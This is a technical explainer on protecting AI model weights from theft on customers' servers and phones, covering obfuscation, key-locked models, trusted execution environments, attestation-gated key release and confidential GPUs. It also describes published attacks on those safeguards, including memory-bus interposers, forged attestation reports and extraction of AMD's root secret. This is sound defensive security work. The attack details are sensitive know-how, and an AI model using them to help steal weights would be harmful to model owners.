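Researchers have proposed many defences. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that half of the proposed defences dealt with intellectual property. Nayan and colleagues suggest that developers rarely adopt them because most available products are tied to one vendor, and the few research tools for file encryption focus on TensorFlow, a framework that accounted for only about 7 per cent of the models they collected. They also gave two graduate students up to a week to reproduce each published project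 whose code was available. Projects that protect model files worked most often, and those that protect memory worked much less often. Two of the vendors Sun and colleagues contacted about leaked models replied that they had no practical solution.

### Disguising the file

Model-file obfuscation makes a model hard to understand but still able to run. An ordinary model file names its layers and follows a published format. Tencent's inference library NCNN can convert a model into a binary file with all the text removed. Another tool, ModelObfuscator, renames the operators (the basic steps of the calculation), repackages the weights and adds extra connections between layers (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*).

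These changes slow down automated searches and anyone trying to work out the architecture. A thief who only wants to use the model can skip that work and, as Sun and colleagues point out, reuse it as a black box, for example by copying the file together with the library that runs it. Someone who controls the running process can also observe the library's calculations, and renaming an operator does not change the matrix it multiplies.

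A developer can also compile the model into program code, so the app contains no separate model file. Xiaomi's MACE turns models into C++, and m2cgen can generate code in more than ten programming languages. A thief then has to find the model inside the program and reconstruct its structure. Several research groups have built decompilers for this purpose, and *NeuroDeX* describes one for models compiled into executable files. Even after compilation, the program must load the weights into memory to run the model.

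### Models that need a key or a particular device

Authorisation schemes alter a model so that a stolen copy gives wrong answers unless the user supplies a secret. MMGuard, one of the schemes Nayan and colleagues describe, adds an extra input for the secret, which is a token.

KeyObf, the scheme proposed by Song and colleagues, makes the weights themselves depend on a key. The developer multiplies a layer's weights and biases by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the layer's output by the same factor. A later step has to multiply by $1/\alpha$ to restore it. KeyObf splits this correction in two:

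$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = e \times k$$

The model file contains $e$, and the app obtains $k$ with the user's key. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the correction is 10, which might be split into the factors 4 and 2.5. Without $k$, the later layers receive numbers of the wrong size. But scaling leaves the ratios between a layer's weights unchanged, so a thief has to find one number for each correction rather than millions of weights. KeyObf also renames operators and disguises the model's structure to make this harder.

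Song and colleagues concede that an attacker may bypass the app's authentication check. They also assume that authorised users don't share their keys and only analyse the model file passively. A phone user who wants to steal the model has no reason to behave that way. The app needs the correct $k$ during inference, so a user who controls the process can read it from memory and apply the correction permanently. NNSplitter, an earlier scheme they summarise, keeps the information needed for recovery in a TEE, so it needs special hardware.

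A developer can also bind a model to one phone by encrypting the file's key so that only that phone's hardware can decrypt it. If the user copies the encrypted file to another phone, the second phone cannot open it. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025), a position paper, proposes TEE-based licences that would prevent users from transferring weights between devices. Vinjam has applied for patents on parts of the design. If the app decrypts the weights into ordinary memory, however, the user can copy them from there and run them on any suitable machine.

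### What file encryption achieves

File encryption protects a model's weights from people who have the file but neither the key nor control of a machine that is using it. Someone who obtains a lost disk, a discarded server drive or a stolen backup cannot read the weights if the key is stored elsewhere.

Encrypting the model file also protects it during download. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained AI libraries but no models, so the apps had to fetch the models after installation. These models may pass through storage and delivery servers run by other companies. Network encryption ends at each of those servers, but an encrypted model file stays encrypted until the app opens it, and the app can use the tag to detect whether anyone has altered the file on the way.

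File encryption prevents casual and large-scale copying. Without it, taking a model requires only downloading an app and unpacking it, which software can do for hundreds of thousands of apps. Nayan and colleagues consider ordinary encryption highly effective against extraction on that scale, because an attacker has to run the apps and get each one to load its model. A thief who wants one model and controls the phone may need little extra effort. Sun and colleagues allowed themselves two hours per app.

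## Running the whole model in protected hardware

A program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) also has to decrypt the weights before using them, but it does so in memory that the operating system and hypervisor cannot read.

### How the processor keeps its own administrator out

SEV-SNP is AMD's version of this technology for server processors. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in detail how it works in *AMD SEV-SNP*. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in the field, but they also list the problems the technology does not solve.

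SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor keep its memory tables, which it needs to run the server, and adds a second table that records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page of memory. The processor checks this table on every relevant access. If the hypervisor swaps two pages of a protected virtual machine, or puts back an old copy of one, the processor raises a fault.

The hypervisor can still read the pages, so the processor also encrypts them. Circuits in the memory controller, which connects the processor to main memory, encrypt data as it leaves the chip and decrypt it when it returns. A small separate processor on the same chip generates a different key for each virtual machine and loads it directly into the memory controller, so no software on the main cores can read it. When a virtual machine pauses, the hardware also encrypts the numbers the virtual machine was working on.

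Memory protection is of little use to a model owner who cannot tell which program is running behind it. The separate processor therefore takes a measurement of the virtual machine as it loads. It uses SHA-384, a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a 48-byte fingerprint. For each page of memory it computes

$$D_i = \mathrm{SHA384}\big(D_{i-1} \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA384}(\text{page}_i) \,\|\, \text{address}_i \,\|\, \text{type}_i \,\|\, \text{permissions}_i\big)$$

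where $D_{i-1}$ is the result for the pages before it and ∥ means joining the data together. The last result is the measurement. Changing one byte of one page, or loading the same pages in a different order, gives a different measurement.

The remote owner also needs to know that the measurement came from a real chip. During manufacture, AMD burns secret values into fuses in each processor. The chip derives a signing key from these values and its firmware versions, so every chip has its own key, and a firmware update changes it. AMD issues a certificate for each key. On request, the chip produces a signed report of about 1 KB, called the attestation. It contains the measurement, the firmware versions, settings such as whether debugging is allowed, and 64 bytes that the virtual machine can set to any value.

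### Enclaves, virtual machines and GPUs

TEEs differ in how much software they contain. Intel's SGX isolates one part of a single program, called an enclave. An enclave holds little code, so it is easier to review. But the first processors with SGX reserved only 128 MB of memory for enclaves, and even a 1.5-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter needs 0.75 GB.

A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that contains a complete virtual machine with its own operating system. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX both work this way. Existing serving software can run in a confidential virtual machine almost unchanged, which is much of the appeal. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the operating system and its services are then inside the protected area, which gives attackers more to target. As a compromise, NVIDIA recommends running each group of containers (packaged programs)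 in its own small virtual machine with a minimal operating system.

The GPU is a separate chip with its own memory, so a TEE on the main processor does not cover it. One solution is to let only the TEE communicate with the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider this design leaky, because the weights still cross the link to the GPU unencrypted. The alternative is a GPU with its own TEE, such as NVIDIA's H100 or its newer Blackwell models. It receives encrypted weights and decrypts them into memory that the rest of the machine cannot access. It also turns off debugging features and signs its own reports.

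An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the 140 GB model needs at least two, and the links between the GPUs also need protection. According to NVIDIA, its HGX B200 and B300 servers encrypt these links for up to eight GPUs. All this data-centre equipment can protect the 70-billion-parameter model on a customer's server, but it does not help the company that ships a model inside a phone app.

### One deployment from start to finish

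Suppose that server has an AMD processor and confidential Blackwell GPUs. The customer's staff control the hypervisor and the storage, while the model owner runs a key service on its own machine.

Before shipping anything, the owner encrypts the weights, because the customer could otherwise copy them from the disk. AES-GCM can encrypt about 69 GB with one nonce before its counter runs out, so a 140 GB file has to be split into at least three pieces. The owner also builds the virtual machine's image, which contains the serving software but no secrets, and calculates the measurement that the image should produce. The key service needs this measurement to check reports against. The build must give the same bytes every time, because a single different timestamp in a file would change the measurement.

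The customer's staff then start the virtual machine. If they could start it without SEV-SNP and still receive the key, the hypervisor could read everything. During the launch, the chip measures the firmware, the kernel, the startup files and options, and the processor's initial state, but nothing that loads afterwards. If the serving software sits on a separate disk, the customer can replace it with a version that writes out the weights, and the measurement will not change. To prevent this, the owner can include a hash of the disk in the measured startup options and have the kernel reject any block that does not match.

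Once the virtual machine is running, it requests the file key from the key service. The service sends back a challenge, a random number that it accepts only once. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair and fills the 64 free bytes of its report with a hash of the challenge and the temporary public key. Without the challenge, the customer could submit an old report, perhaps from a virtual machine that he has since broken into and whose temporary private key he now holds. If the hash did not cover the public key, he could forward a genuine report and have the service send the file key to his own program.

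The virtual machine needs a report from each GPU as well as from the processor. If the owner accepts the processor's report alone, an approved virtual machine might load the weights onto a GPU whose protection is turned off, where the host could read them. NVIDIA fuses a key into its GPUs for signing these reports. In NVIDIA's design, the key service passes all the reports to an attestation service, which compares them with a list of approved measurements and can also send them to the chip makers' own services to be checked.

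Checking AMD's report takes six steps, according to Asad and colleagues. In essence, the service fetches the certificate for the chip's key, follows the chain of signatures back to AMD's root certificate, looks for the key on AMD's list of revoked certificates, verifies the report's signature and reads the contents. Each check stops a different trick:

- Without the signature check, the customer could simply write a report himself.
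- If the service downloads the root certificate each time instead of keeping its own copy, someone on the network can substitute a false one.
- If it ignores the revocation list, it will accept signatures from a key that AMD has withdrawn.
- If it does not read the contents, it will accept a malicious program, because a valid signature only shows that the report came from a real AMD chip.

The attestation report includes the debugging setting, which must be off, and the firmware version, which must be recent enough to have no known flaws. The model's owner also has to keep the list of approved measurements current. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which the intruder starts an old version of the serving software that the owner retired because of a security hole. If its measurement is still on the list, the old version receives the key that decrypts the weights, and the intruder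 uses the hole to steal them.

After every check passes, the service encrypts the file key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the virtual machine that produced the report can decrypt the file key. An owner who skips this encryption and relies on the network connection alone must make sure that the connection ends inside that virtual machine. The service must also have no other way of giving out the key, because an intruder could use it to avoid the checks.

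Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. A cloud company's service is convenient and may already support attestation, but the cloud company can access it. An owner who runs the service on its own machine avoids that risk, but has to write the attestation checks correctly and secure a connection over the internet. The service can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. This is difficult in practice because some virtual-machine TEEs have no permanent storage for a key. They recommend logging every decryption wherever the service runs and, for especially risky models, keeping the service offline except when a model has to start.

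The virtual machine can now copy the encrypted weights from the customer's storage into protected memory, check the tags and decrypt them. It then encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU. Most devices cannot read a protected virtual machine's private memory, so the data passes through shared pages, which the hypervisor can read. A program that puts unencrypted weights in a shared page, or caches them on an ordinary disk, exposes them to the host. Newer AMD systems can let an attested device read private memory directly, which removes the extra copying, if the device and the operating system support it.

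Finally, the model starts answering requests. The serving program should be able to send out answers and very little else, because the customer controls the network and the weights could leak through any other open connection. The virtual machine loses its memory key when it shuts down, so it has to request the file key again at every start. A customer who wants a server with no outside connection therefore needs the key service on site, where the customer may be able to tamper with it.

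### A common format for the release conditions

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification for writing down the conditions under which a key service may release a model's key. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* quotes Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, as saying "WCM protects the model from the customer."

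Siddique explains the manifest format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the required hardware reports and the approved measurements of the serving software. The model's builder signs it, as does a custodian, who runs the key service. The service then follows much the same exchange as in the deployment above, with a single-use challenge and a temporary key tied to the report. It must be configured in advance to accept a specific manifest, because a customer could write and sign a more permissive one.

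The specification also requires the virtual machine to renew its authorisation at set intervals after the key is released. If it fails to do so, it must stop serving and wipe the key. This lets the owner withdraw a model when a contract ends or a flaw comes to light, but only if the serving program enforces the rule and has a clock that the customer cannot turn back. Wiping the key leaves the decrypted weights in memory, so the program has to erase those too. Siddique concedes that a change of status in the Python code does not prove that a real system has wiped its memory.

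OPAQUE supplies 91 conformance tests with the specification. They cover the signatures on the manifest, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of models derived from the original. Help Net Security reports 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests at the four levels. All of them check the protocol's logic against made-up certificates, and none verifies a GPU's signature. Passing the tests therefore shows that a program implements the rules correctly, but is little evidence that a particular server can protect secrets.

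The public demonstration has the same limitation. It runs the key service and the serving program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation reports and a placeholder for the key. In Siddique's own run, which used no model or protected hardware, the service released the placeholder for an approved measurement and refused to release it for a changed one. OPAQUE says it has also completed the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. A model owner would still need to repeat that test on the machine it plans to use.

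### What the protection costs

NVIDIA claimed in 2026 that inference with confidential computing reaches up to 98 per cent of normal performance. It tested an 8-bit version of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion of its 397 billion weights for each token. The model ran on an HGX B300 server with Intel TDX and generated 1,024-token answers. The table shows how much throughput (tokens per second) each GPU lost with confidential computing turned on.

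| Simultaneous requests | Loss with prompts of 1,024 tokens | Loss with prompts of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average loss over the 14 measurements is 3.9 per cent, and the worst is 7.5. "Up to 98 per cent" therefore fairly describes the better results, but a customer with many short requests should expect less. The figures are NVIDIA's own for its hardware, with one model and one serving program, SGLang. The test used modified versions of SGLang and a supporting library, so a server without those changes may be slower. The table leaves out the wait for the first token, although NVIDIA lists it among its measurements.

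Most of the cost during inference comes from starting jobs on the GPU. The processor divides the model's arithmetic into many small programs, or kernels, and sends the GPU a command to start each one. With confidential computing, each command takes extra time because of the encryption. If a job takes time $t$ and the protection adds a fixed delay $a$, the share of throughput lost is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{a}{t + a}$$

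Suppose, for illustration, that the delay is 5 microseconds. A job of 20 microseconds loses 20 per cent, but a job of 1,000 microseconds loses only 0.5 per cent. This helps explain why long prompts, which give the GPU more work per job, lost less in most of NVIDIA's tests. Serving software can also reduce the loss by recording a sequence of kernels and starting them with one command.

By the same reasoning, a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights for every token might lose less than Qwen, because each token takes about four times as much arithmetic. But splitting the model across several GPUs makes each job smaller again, so the owner would have to measure the loss.

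Encryption also slows the transfer of data between main memory and the GPU, because the processor has to encrypt everything it sends and the GPU has to decrypt it. If encryption cut the link's speed to a tenth, for example, the 140 GB model would take 55 seconds to transfer instead of five and a half. This happens only once per start. Afterwards the weights stay on the GPU, and only prompts and answers cross the link, which is very little data. A server that lacks GPU memory and keeps fetching weights from main memory would be slowed on every token. Attestation normally takes place only at startup, so it adds no time to individual requests.

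### What the hardware leaves open

The serving program has to read whatever the customer sends. If the code that interprets requests has a bug, a specially written request may let the customer run their own code inside the virtual machine, where the weights are unencrypted. Attestation would not reveal this, because it identifies the software loaded at the start, which is still the approved version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the kernel, the Python interpreter and libraries such as PyTorch among the possible sources of such bugs, and advise starting from an empty image and adding only what the model needs. Even a program without bugs might have a function for exporting weights, so reviewers have to check for one before they approve it.

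A TEE protects memory, but the program has to protect its own storage and network traffic. If the program crashes and saves an image of its memory to the customer's disk, that image may contain weights. Logs and caches can hold questions and answers. The program has to encrypt all these files itself, but the customer can still replace a file with an older copy whose authentication tag is valid. The hypervisor can observe when the virtual machine pauses, how long its operations take and which pages of memory it uses. On older AMD processors, it can also look for patterns in the encrypted memory, but newer processors can hide the encrypted data from it.

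A TEE also does not stop the customer from training a surrogate model on the model's answers. It is vulnerable to physical attacks and to attestations forged with a signing key extracted from a chip. AMD's design assumes that whoever houses the server will not tamper with the hardware, which is a less safe assumption for a customer than for a large cloud company.

### Closed models on customers' premises

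NVIDIA notes that companies that have to keep their data in-house have often been limited to open models or models they build themselves. In December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a way for these companies to use closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Other developers may have similar offers.

*AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models will run in customers' data centres through a service called AWS AI Factories. The customer provides the space and electricity, while AWS supplies the chips, storage and software and manages the installation (Infobae, *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos*, 2026). OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way (Business Quarter, *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities*, 2026). Questions and answers stay on the premises,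 but AWS manages the equipment through one of its cloud regions.

It is not yet clear how many customers use the service. Wheatley describes the Turkish bank Akbank as an early adopter that already runs Claude this way. Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) says only that the bank is looking closely at the offer and that the Brazilian oil company Petrobras is exploring it. AWS estimates that an installation takes three to six months once the data centre is ready.

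Unlike in the deployment described above, AWS runs the machines here, so the customer presumably has physical access to them but no administrator account. The model owner therefore doesn't have to defend against a customer with administrator access, as long as it is willing to rely on AWS. AWS says that its Nitro v7 hardware gives its own operators no access to customers' data, and Infobae relays a report that this was one reason Anthropic agreed to the plan. Amazon also says it meets security requirements that Anthropic set, according to Clubic. However, the promise about operators concerns the customer's data, and Business Quarter does not mention how AWS encrypts the model's weights or whether the release of their key depends on attestation. AI Factories therefore cannot yet count as an example of the full procedure.

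The Canadian developer Cohere uses confidential computing mainly to protect its customers' data. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere has added it to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate installation, to prevent both Cohere and the cloud provider from reading the customer's data. Cohere plans to publish the complete serving software for auditors to inspect, which it can do without revealing its model if the weights stay in a separate encrypted file.

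## How protected hardware has been broken

A model owner who relies on a TEE assumes that nobody can learn secrets from the encrypted memory and that only a genuine chip can sign an attestation report. Since 2025, researchers have proved both assumptions wrong on server processors from Intel and AMD, in one case without physical access to the machine.

### Encryption that repeats itself

A TEE's data crosses the memory bus, the wires between the processor and main memory, in encrypted form. On current servers the encryption is deterministic, which means that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext (the encrypted version) until the key changes. The processor mixes the address into the calculation:

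$$C = E_K(\text{address}, P)$$

where $P$ is the data, $K$ the key and $C$ the ciphertext. Suppose a program stores either YES or NO at address 100, and someone connected to the bus records the traffic. The ciphertexts here are invented.

| Moment | Address | Stored value | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | YES | 7F2C |
| 2 | 100 | NO | B01E |
| 3 | 100 | YES | 7F2C |
| 4 | 200 | YES | 49D3 |

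The observer cannot decrypt 7F2C, but he can tell that the program stored the same value at moments 1 and 3. If he knows that the first value was YES, perhaps because he sent the request that caused it, he can recognise every later YES at that address. He can build a dictionary this way wherever a program stores one of a few possible values.

A dictionary of known ciphertexts is of little use against model weights, because one AES block holds eight 16-bit weights and has $2^{128}$ possible contents. Cryptographic keys are more exposed, because software that signs a message works through its secret key a few bits at a time and uses those bits to pick a number from a small table. Careful programmers make this code take the same steps whatever the key is, so that its timing reveals nothing about the key. But the chosen number still passes through memory, and an observer who recognises its ciphertext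 learns those bits of the key. With four bits per step, the observer can recover a 256-bit key by distinguishing between 16 possibilities 64 times.

Intel's earlier chips for personal computers did not have this weakness. Their encryption varied with every write, so repeated values looked different. They also kept a tree of counters and checks, with its top stored inside the processor, to detect anyone altering memory or putting back an old copy. Intel dropped the tree for servers because extending it to cover more memory slows programs down, according to Johnson, Makaram and colleagues in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2021). Each additional level lets the tree protect eight times as much memory, but the processor then has to fetch that level from memory too. Server chips raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues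 in *TEE.fail* (2025). Covering 2,048 times as much memory would have taken four more levels.

Johnson and colleagues at Intel compared the two designs and reported that they protect equally well against software attacks. Against hardware attacks, however, the server design no longer prevents memory from being altered or replaced with old copies, and it keeps data confidential only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once. This weakness came from the change that made room for language models, and Intel had published the limitation four years before the attacks described below.

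### Attacks on the memory bus

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker with physical access could work out which parts of memory a program used. The attacker placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot and read the addresses on the bus, which were not encrypted. The equipment reportedly cost about $170,000, so companies that relied on TEEs could still regard such attacks as impractical outside a laboratory.

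Two groups published much cheaper attacks in the autumn of 2025. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses a passive interposer, which reads signals without changing them. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the interposer can be built from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. WireTap used the dictionary method to recover an Intel SGX server's attestation key.

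Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an active interposer that costs about $50. The same team had helped develop BadRAM, a 2024 attack that made two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with checks at start-up. The new device behaves normally until those checks are over, as its designers explain in The Hacker News (2025). It then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls, which lets the attacker alter encrypted memory or restore old copies. On Intel's SGX, the attacker can read and write protected memory at will. The attack also works against AMD's SEV-SNP.

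The WireTap researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), describe the two attacks as complementary, with WireTap aimed mainly at confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly at integrity. Intel recommends an optional integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode stores a short checksum with each 64-byte line of memory. The checksum covers the encrypted data and its address, but Intel (2026) does not list a version number among its inputs, so it may not detect an old line that an attacker restores to its original address. The mode also leaves the encryption deterministic, and its checksum cannot detect a passive listener, who changes nothing in memory.

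WireTap and Battering RAM both worked on DDR4, an older generation of memory. TEE.fail extended passive listening to the faster DDR5 in current servers, again for under $1,000. The WireTap researchers disclosed the attack in October 2025 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. Chuang and colleagues tested it on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors.

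| Attack | Interposer | Memory | Approximate cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Passive | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key for Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | Active | DDR4 | $50 | Reading and writing of protected memory on Intel SGX; also breaks AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | Passive | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key for Intel SGX and TDX; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

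The Intel machine in TEE.fail had the attestation status "UpToDate", meaning it had every security update. Chuang and colleagues recovered the key that such a machine uses to certify its other attestation keys, and could then sign any SGX or TDX report they liked.

Chuang and colleagues' result on AMD was narrower. They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, inside a protected virtual machine. Zen 5 processors can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from someone reading the wires. A timeline on the website Unmitigated Risk credits TEE.fail with extracting AMD's attestation keys too, but Chuang and colleagues do not claim that. The attack also requires control of the operating system, so a technician could not carry it out with only the device and a few minutes alone in the server room.

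### From a signing key to a model key

For a model owner, a stolen signing key is worse than a leak of a few values from memory. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model is meant for a customer's Intel server, and the customer has extracted that server's signing key. He uses it to sign a report containing the measurement of the approved serving software, the owner's single-use challenge and his own public key, none of which is secret. The key service confirms that the signature traces back to Intel, Intel has not revoked the key, the firmware is current and the measurement is on its list. It then sends the file key to an ordinary program outside any TEE, and that program decrypts all 140 GB.

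The GPU's separate report does not prevent this. Chuang and colleagues ran the work without any protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation check by using a report from a GPU in a different computer. They demonstrated this on two applications, including a front end for a language model, built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in Intel's TEEs. The GPU report was genuine, but it only proved that a protected GPU existed somewhere. The approved software would normally make sure that the GPU belonged to its own machine, but here no approved software was running inside a TEE.

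The owner might never notice the theft, because the key service would log what looked like a normal start. The attacker needs only one successful request, since the weights do not change afterwards. Encrypting each customer's copy with a different key would not limit the damage, because every copy contains the same weights.

An attacker can also steal a key without forging a report. Secret Network, a blockchain, stores the same master key in the enclave of every computer that validates its transactions. Chuang and colleagues extracted one computer's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key. An owner who lets protected servers pass the model's key to one another takes the same risk, because an attacker needs to break only the least protected server to get the key.

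### A root secret extracted by software

Interposers require someone to open the server, but in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the secret behind AMD's attestation keys from Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP.

To derive its signing key, each of these chips starts with a root secret in its fuses. In simplified form, this is the value for version 255, and the chip applies a hash function, which is practically impossible to reverse, once for each step down:

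$$s_{v-1} = H(s_v), \qquad s_{255} = \text{root secret}$$

Firmware version 10 receives $s_{10}$, from which it can calculate the values for versions 9 and below but not for version 11. An attacker who breaks into old firmware can therefore sign reports only as old firmware, and a key service that requires a recent version will reject them. This protection fails if the attacker has the root secret, because anyone with it can calculate the key for every version, including those AMD has not released.

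Shen and Qin combined two flaws to recover the root secret held in the chip's fuses. AMD had disclosed the first flaw in 2021 without technical details, and Shen and Qin found a way to use it to run their own code on the small processor that handles attestation. That alone would have given them only the keys for old firmware. They then found that the chip stops software from reading the fuses but not from writing to them, which was enough to recover the secret. The attacker needs full administrative control of the host, including the ability to replace its firmware, which an administrator can often do over a remote-management connection. Voltage attacks published in 2021 had already recovered such secrets from Milan and earlier processors, but they involved opening the machine.

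AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) covers only the first stage and describes it as a legacy attack that cannot work on firmware issued since 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the second stage, AMD replied that an internal expert saw no need for action because that stage depended on the first. This reply does not help a model owner whose host is the attacker, though it would reassure an administrator who keeps his own server up to date. According to Shen and Qin, the host can reinstall the old firmware, and the chip cannot prevent this. Once the host has the root secret, it can also forge a report showing the latest version.

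Working code for the attack is public, so a thief would not need to repeat Shen and Qin's research. Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors check their firmware more thoroughly and are not vulnerable to the attack's first stage. A cautious owner would have its key service reject Milan processors unless it trusts everyone who has administered them.

Researchers have found other software attacks on SEV-SNP, including CacheWarp, which restored old data in a protected virtual machine, and EntrySign, which let an attacker load custom microcode (the processor's lowest-level program). AMD responded with updates that raised the version number, so a key service can exclude vulnerable machines by requiring the new version, unless the attacker can sign as any version.

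### Leakage from the chips that do the arithmetic

Processors and AI accelerators also reveal information through their power use, electromagnetic emissions and timing. Changing a bit in a circuit uses a little energy, so the power a chip draws depends slightly on the numbers it is multiplying. An attacker who knows the inputs can try several guesses for a weight, predict how the signal would vary over many runs for each, and keep the guess that best fits the measurements.

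Two recent attacks used electromagnetic emissions from small AI chips to recover details of the models running on them. TPUXtract, from North Carolina State University (2024), worked out the architecture of models on Google's Edge TPU, one layer at a time. BarraCUDA, presented in 2025, recovered weights from NVIDIA's Jetson modules, which are small computers with a built-in GPU. Both attacks need equipment close to the chip, which an attacker who owns the device can arrange. Neither was carried out on a data-centre GPU, where a far larger model and thousands of simultaneous calculations would make the signals harder to separate.

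Software can also read some of these signals. Shen and Qin cite attacks in which a hypervisor extracted cryptographic secrets from an AMD virtual machine using the processor's own power readings or performance counters. Newer AMD processors can hide the counters. Timing reveals less about a model's weights, because a matrix multiplication normally takes the same steps whatever numbers it contains. But it can reveal the sizes of the matrices, and in a mixture-of-experts model, which weights are used depends on the question.

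Deterministic encryption can also expose the model more directly. Shen and Qin cite CipherSteal (2025), which recovered the inputs of neural networks running in TEEs by observing ciphertexts. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack of the same kind, HyperTheft, which extracted weights. Hiding ciphertexts from the hypervisor should stop the software version of such attacks, but not an attacker with an interposer.

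### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD do not dispute the findings about memory-bus attacks, but say their products were never meant to withstand them. Intel refers to its 2021 paper and does not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position for DDR5 servers and adds the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 to the list of affected processors. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it will not release a mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption engine of existing processors by microcode, so an update could not fix the weakness.

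The manufacturers have a good case when a model runs on rented GPUs in a large cloud company's data centre. Guards, cameras and locked cages keep outsiders away from the servers, and the company has its reputation to protect. But KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as ways an attacker might reach a motherboard, and a model valuable enough to interest an intelligence agency needs protection against both.

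On a customer's own server, the attacker whom manufacturers exclude from their threat models is the customer, who owns the building, employs the administrators and can keep a server open on a workbench indefinitely. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) concludes from these exclusions that users have to trust the place where the host is located. A model owner who chose confidential computing because they do not trust the customer cannot meet that condition. The contract may still deter the customer, but it would also do so without a TEE.

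The managed installations that AWS offers in customers' data centres fall in between. AWS runs the machines, so a customer would have to break into the operating system before repeating TEE.fail, and would need similar access for the Milan attack.

Phones do not use these server processors, so neither the attacks nor the scope statements apply to them directly. But a phone's user has full physical access to it, and the Edge TPU and Jetson results suggest that small devices are easier to measure than servers.

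### Proving where a machine stands

An attestation report identifies the code and the chip, but not the building the chip is in. If guarded buildings are the main defence against interposers, the key service needs another way to check whether the chip is in one.

Each signing key belongs to one chip, and the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that chip's identity number. A thief who has extracted the key from his own server can forge everything else in an attestation report, but he cannot make the report appear to come from a chip in a cloud company's data centre. A key service can therefore keep a list of approved processors and reject reports from all others. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, along with checks of a machine's location, and report that several blockchain projects are introducing them.

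*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation running the machines should vouch for them. The organisation reads each chip's identity number in its own data centre and signs a certificate for it. The key service checks the attestation report as usual, then compares the number in the report with the one in the certificate. If the organisation sells or loses a machine, it can withdraw the certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel processors, a negligible delay because it runs only once per start. Sakurai, who works for the software's publisher, Acompany, tested the Arm version only in emulation because no commercial hardware existed.

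Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, use a second chip found in many servers, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records the software that the machine loads at start-up and signs the record. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its data centres. The protected virtual machine supplies two reports, one signed by the processor and one by the TPM, and the key service checks that both describe the same start-up on the same machine. This prevents an operator from combining a TPM report from a real data centre with a processor report from a machine he keeps elsewhere. Rezabek and colleagues proved that the design works in a formal model and built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. AMD's processors do not yet record enough about what loads after the launch to support the design.

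| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | The key service must trust the organisation's physical security |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel | Tied to Intel's identity numbers |
| AMD's VLEK, a signing key issued to a cloud company | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD | Apparently not open to other organisations |
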